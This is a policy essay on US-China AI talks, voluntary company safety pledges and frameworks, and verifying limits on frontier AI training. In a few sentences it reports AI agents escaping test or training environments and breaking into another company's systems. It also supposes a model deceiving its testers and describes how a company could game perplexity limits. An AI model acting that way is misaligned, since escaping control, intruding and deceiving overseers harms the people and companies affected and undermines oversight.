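Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the U.S. and Chinese governments should each be able to warn the other quickly if a model from its own country caused a serious incident. He also said that their dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release. But Berkowitz points out that neither government has said which incidents would count or what it would tell the other. Public statements still did not say who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

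Without a definition of an incident, a government that keeps quiet can always say that the event was not serious enough to report. The other side would also have to learn of the incident some other way before it could detect the breach. Even when a line exists, a government may not answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, therefore stresses that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

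Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two different ways in one interview. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

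The first version would demand a lot, because a strict reading would rule out letting defensive guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. Both navies have guns that can be set to do this, since a person would be too slow. The second version would change almost nothing, since no government is known to have let software start a major operation. The interview is an American account that China has not confirmed, and more than a week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

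### Sixteen companies and the White House

Companies have made promises that outsiders can at least partly check. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and publishing reports on what their models can and cannot do.

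*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of whether companies kept these promises. It scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

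The average score was 53 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight in the second group averaged 44.6 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent.

These percentages measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero for it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in detail, but some disclosure was possible, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each documented two of the three indicators.

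Other scores overstate the companies' compliance. Watermarking and labeling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2 percent, but eight of the 16 companies did not make models that generate audio or images, and most of those eight passed without doing anything. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The researchers also gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undercut it.

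The study has no figures from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored better because its business practices already fitted the promises. This is the problem of depth again, since the companies that found the promises easy may have signed first. The two groups had also promised slightly different things. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one had nothing to carry out. The September text applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

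Companies were also slow to keep their promises to governments about testing. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let Britain's institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. The record improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings.

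### Who published a safety framework

In the most specific company pledge, made at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will measure severe risks and at what point a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to a UK government press release. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reports that they were expected to share their work before the Paris summit.

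Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list, although the organizers had approached others, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Days before the Paris summit, Britain updated its official page on the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to list 20 companies. The new signatories were the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

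Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul pledge | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Between the Seoul summit and spring 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
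| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic's fellow newcomer MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Three companies already had a framework, so the pledge changed nothing for them at first. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. This is better evidence of an effect than most of the older pledges offer. xAI's document was only a draft, and the company missed its own three-month target for a final version, which it published that August.

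None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed separate safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test models, protect data and be open about a model's limits, similar to the promises made to the White House. The commitments do not include the central element of the Seoul pledge, which is to name in advance a level of risk at which the company would stop.

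### How companies loosened their frameworks

According to METR, companies' frontier AI safety frameworks commonly include conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and plans to update the policy over time. The companies wrote these rules for themselves and kept the right to change them, and several have done so.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework. It stopped tracking models' ability to persuade people as a category of severe risk, and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. In its own framework, revised in February 2025, Google similarly said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

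Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. It also said it would consider delaying a model if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances.

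That is a serious argument, and it also applies to states in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But it applied equally in 2024, when these companies promised governments in Seoul that they would hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The pledge had no exception for competition. None of the three has formally withdrawn, and nobody has shown that any of them released a model above its own threshold, so "reinterpretation" describes the change better than "breach." Still, the change removed much of what had made the pledge demanding.

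Some promises about publication were simpler, and breaches were easier to see. Google had promised the White House a safety report for every significant new release, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it some weeks later. Google called the early version experimental. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The accusation is debatable, because those commitments include transparency but set no deadline for it.

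OpenAI also made one numerical promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and former staff said the team had received far less than the promised share. Outsiders could not measure the team's share and learned of the reported shortfall only because people inside the company talked, much as defectors exposed the Soviet weapons program.

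### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have since given outsiders internal access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

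OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four organizations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

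These arrangements provide more verification than any of the government pledges on AI. An assessor with an employee's access could discover whether a company had tested a model properly or ignored its own threshold, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for regulators who can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds. Readers also cannot see what a company redacted, so they cannot judge whether the redaction was narrow. Both arrangements were weeks old at the start of December 2026, too recent to show how either company treats an embarrassing report.

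### Where law has taken over

The European Union has turned many of the companies' pledges into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Protection from theft was also the White House promise on which companies scored worst. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

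The Commission also endorsed a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The law's duties still apply to both companies, and to any Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the Seoul promise legally binding on the biggest American companies, but lets them decide most of what their frameworks contain. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rewriting a framework is less risky than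 ignoring it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 that requires faster incident reporting and is due to take effect in January 2027.

President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, although Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

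China has regulated public chatbots and other generative AI services since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their models with the authorities. The assessment has dealt mainly with politically forbidden content, discrimination and personal data. The rules do not directly address severe risks such as help with biological weapons, so Chinese developers' voluntary promises matter more for those risks.

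## What does the record imply for new commitments on frontier AI safety?

The United States and China would probably keep a promise that only humans may launch nuclear weapons, because they would give up almost nothing by doing so. They would probably break a promise to cap or pause AI development, unless each could watch the other's data centers and react before the other finished a forbidden model. Between these extremes, advance notice of large training runs looks the most promising, because it would give each side useful information without requiring either to stop training.

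### What outsiders can observe

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gathers estimates of how detectable these sites are. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes these sites from other buildings.

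Sales records and company documents show who owns most of the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It located the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, but it looked only for large, conspicuous sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. Even 100,000 chips would fill ten sites small enough that satellites might miss them.

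New chips are easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms in South Korea and the United States make the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to an approved data center, which would leave only existing chips to search for. They consider technical feasibility but not politics. China would have to trust a system that depends mostly on companies in countries friendly to the United States, and open its own chip factories to inspectors.

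Inspectors inside a data center could learn much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks. Some are built into the chips, some are placed around them, such as taps on network cables, and some rely on people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests borrowing from the American-Russian nuclear treaties, which allowed a limited number of visits, under strict procedures, to count specific hardware.

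### What outsiders cannot observe

Research on better algorithms is hard to detect because much of it needs little computing power. According to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers made about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

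Insiders may also reveal a secret project. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, and ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find such a project. But AI systems are doing more of the research, and a copied program is harder to find than a team of scientists.

Companies also use models they have not released. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included data on three such models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best one Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. A satellite could have shown that Anthropic's data centers were running, but not which models they had produced.

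An agreement based on computing power could miss some frontier models. Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Biden's revoked order on AI used 10²⁶ as its reporting threshold, and California's law uses it too.

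If each chip sustains about 40 percent of its peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A site of that size, which satellites might miss, would be too slow for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 290 days, but it could finish a run of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Developers might also link several small sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies as a core problem for checks on computing power.

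### Six proposals

The table rates the chance that the United States and China would both keep each pledge for five years if they accepted it. "Good" means better than two in three, and "poor" means worse than one in three. The ratings are judgments based on the seventeen older pledges, and they assume that governments agree to no new inspections.

| Proposal | Depth | Who could detect a breach, and how fast | Who pays | Possible response | Chance |
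|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Very low | Almost nobody | Nobody | Little | Good |
| Sharing information on incidents | Low on paper, higher for an embarrassing incident | Foreign victims within days; otherwise insiders, if anyone | The company at fault and its government | Stop sharing | Good if the harm crosses a border, poor if not |
| Notice of large training runs | Medium | Satellites and chip records, in weeks or months | Companies and armed forces, in lost secrecy | Stop giving notice | About even |
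| Common safety tests | Low to medium | Anyone within weeks for released models; insiders for others | Companies, in time and money | Lost customers, or fines where a law applies | Good for released models, poor for internal ones |
| Limits on capability | High | Auditors inside companies | The leading companies and their country | Exceed the limit too | Poor |
| Pause | Highest | Satellites for large sites, perhaps never for algorithms | The leading companies and their investors | Resume development | Poor beyond a few months |

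The nuclear pledge has the best rating but would change the least. Extending it to early warning would restrict how armed forces use secret systems, and pledges of that kind have the worst record.

Governments are likely to report an incident that the other side will discover anyway. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, two days after it happened and hours after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Outsiders may discover some AI incidents too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company may notice such an intrusion without the developer's help. If a model deceives its testers inside a laboratory, however, only insiders know, and they may be tempted to leave it out of a report, much as governments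 left secret projects out of the biological declarations. The American-Chinese channel would be easier to judge if the governments defined an incident by something outsiders can see, such as a model entering another company's systems without permission.

A company that sells in many countries would rather pass one set of safety tests than ten, so agreeing on common tests is partly a coordination problem, which unenforced norms handle well. Once a model is on the market, anyone can pay for access and repeat the tests. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing would be harder, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The two governments could share testing methods more easily than the tests themselves.

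Limits and pauses fail on most of the predictors. They restrict something companies and governments are doing on a large scale, they burden the leaders most, and the obvious response to a breach is to abandon the agreement. Short pauses are still possible. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment. By November it had a newer unreleased model, so the pause cannot have lasted long, and it did not affect what rivals did.

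A cap or pause can also become harder to keep over time. If researchers keep finding better methods that nobody may use, whoever breaks the agreement can apply all of them at once. In the earlier repeated-game example, a state that puts a weight of 0.9 on the next period loses 18 units of future cooperation if caught. Suppose cheating gains 2 units at first and unused methods add 2 more every three months. The gain reaches 18 after two years, and beyond that point even certain detection will not deter cheating. If the cheater wins the race outright, the other side may have no way to punish it afterward.

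### Choosing what to measure

The debate between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how much depends on which measurements are used. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for how well the company's models, back to GPT-3.5, predict text. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

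Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into a broader proposal in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, the pledge is too vague for any company to break.

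The measure is called perplexity, which OpenAI describes as its "closest approximation of model IQ". During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. If p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over all the words, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

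Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a combined scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

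The second objection is that a company could make its score look worse without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to words that do occur.

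A milder trick works too. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 learns to treat one common word as almost impossible, with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰. If that word makes up one in 200 words of the test text, the average loss rises by about 40/200 = 0.2, and perplexity rises to 4 × e^0.2, or about 4.9. The company's model then looks much weaker on paper, although it has lost only the ability to predict one word.

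Auditors would catch anything this crude. Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, worry more about changes that may have an innocent purpose, such as a new way of splitting text into pieces or a training goal other than predicting the next word. They propose technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and an independent body to decide disputes. They favor the limit with those additions, though they would prefer one that also restricted unused algorithmic progress.

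Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues accept that this is a gap but see it as a reason to add more limits. They think a first standard would make the next one easier to adopt.

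Kaplan would also track what a model can do after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each measure misses something, and the ones most directly related to the danger are the hardest for outsiders to check.

| Measure | Main weakness | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Misses better algorithms | Inspectors, with help from satellites and chip records | During training |
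| Perplexity | Misses reinforcement learning | Auditors inside the company | During and after pretraining |
| Tested ability, including evading monitors | Misses abilities the tests do not bring out | Auditors, or anyone after release | After training |
| Speeding up AI research | No agreed way to measure it | Auditors with access to staff and records | Once the company uses the model |

Epoch AI considers computing power an increasingly unreliable guide to ability, but one that still has advantages many alternatives lack. For an agreement between rival states, the main advantage is that they can check computing power without seeing the model. Measuring perplexity suits companies that already admit auditors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. By publishing their scores, these two companies have shown each other more than most governments do. Getting every frontier developer to agree would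 be much harder, as The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts.

### Warning in place of a cap

Rival governments might agree to monitoring of AI training even if they would not agree to limits on it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes that the United States and China declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing power and let a joint technical body monitor it. Neither side would have to stop training, and each would have more time to prepare for what the other was building and be less likely to react to a rumor.

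The closest precedent is encouraging. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have notified each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to do so. But that agreement was binding, and satellites can detect a missile launch anyway, so a state gains almost nothing by keeping quiet. A training run is easier to hide, especially near the threshold.

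Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, makes the proposal conditional on both governments expecting the race to continue. If a lead of a few months could bring lasting dominance, the leader would lose by revealing its plans, and only the side that was behind would want the agreement. Nobody knows whether a short lead in AI could be decisive. Governments that believe it could be have the most reason to want warning from others and to withhold their own.

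Monitoring also reveals more than compliance. Records of chip use could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them infer secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more. Daley therefore proposes that the two sides test in advance what each monitoring method gives away, and that the inspected country be allowed to verify what inspectors collected. Daley says it is still "conjecture" whether this can work against a hostile state.

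How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. A similar dispute over AI could lead to an agreement that covers only what is easy to observe and leaves out secret algorithmic research.

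Fast detection matters more for AI commitments than it did for most older pledges. Debris from a missile test stays in orbit however quickly others discover the test, but if inspectors find a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model, they can no longer prevent the harm. Daley wants monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and agreed consequences that grow with the offense, such as closer inspection or loss of market access. Loss of market access would be the kind of penalty that got China to negotiate in 2015.

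### How far the older norms are a guide

A rule for AI can go out of date before anyone enforces it, unlike the 25-year rule that the space agencies set in 2002, because the physics of orbits doesn't change. In early 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the size of training runs relied on pretraining, a method that might be reaching its limits. Pretraining has since accelerated, according to OpenAI's data, but Caputo was right that much of the progress would come from other sources. International experts spent two decades developing the monitoring system later used for the nuclear test ban, but an AI agreement would need its technical rules within months and would have to keep changing them.

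A single breach may also matter more in frontier AI. The world could absorb hundreds of Chinese break-ins at Western companies and the destruction of four satellites, but even 95 percent compliance would not be enough if one secret model gave its owner a decisive advantage or escaped control. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, for which nonbinding declarations were least effective in the most important cases.

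Companies, rather than governments, decide which frontier AI systems to build. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules. A government that signs a pledge is therefore making a promise about companies' conduct, which it can keep only through law or pressure. The number of relevant companies will probably grow, since OpenAI expects models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, to approach today's frontier.

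Most of these differences suggest that AI pledges will fare worse than the older ones, but the similarities should help. Few companies can train frontier models today, all of them depend on chips from the same few suppliers, and a large data center is about as hard to hide as a rocket stage. Most developers are also commercial firms, and in the record such firms kept pledges more often than armed forces did.

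The commercial advantage may be smaller than it looks, however. Operators of geostationary satellites have their own future satellites to protect, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. And once a model becomes important to national security, the pledge applies to the same people who broke most of the others.

### A step toward law or a substitute

Many supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a step toward law, and some cases fit that view. American regulators gave satellite companies a binding five-year limit 20 years after the space agencies agreed on the 25-year rule. The process was faster in AI, where California's law on safety frameworks took effect 20 months after companies promised such frameworks in Seoul. A voluntary period lets regulators see what companies can do, and companies that already comply have less reason to resist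 a rule.

The objection to voluntary promises is that they can remove the pressure for binding ones. Forty years after members of the Biological Weapons Convention adopted yearly declarations, the treaty still has no inspectors. The declarations gave governments something to show in the meantime, though they did not cause the lack of inspectors. American regulators withdrew their proposed rule on rocket stages while the largest launch company was improving without one.

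AI companies are pushing both for and against regulation. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, which gives it an interest in rules that bind its rivals. But when OpenAI published policy ideas in the spring, Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw them as a cover for avoiding regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, but also pointed to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies the industry favors. Brockman, who signed the November proposal for limits, is one of its major donors.
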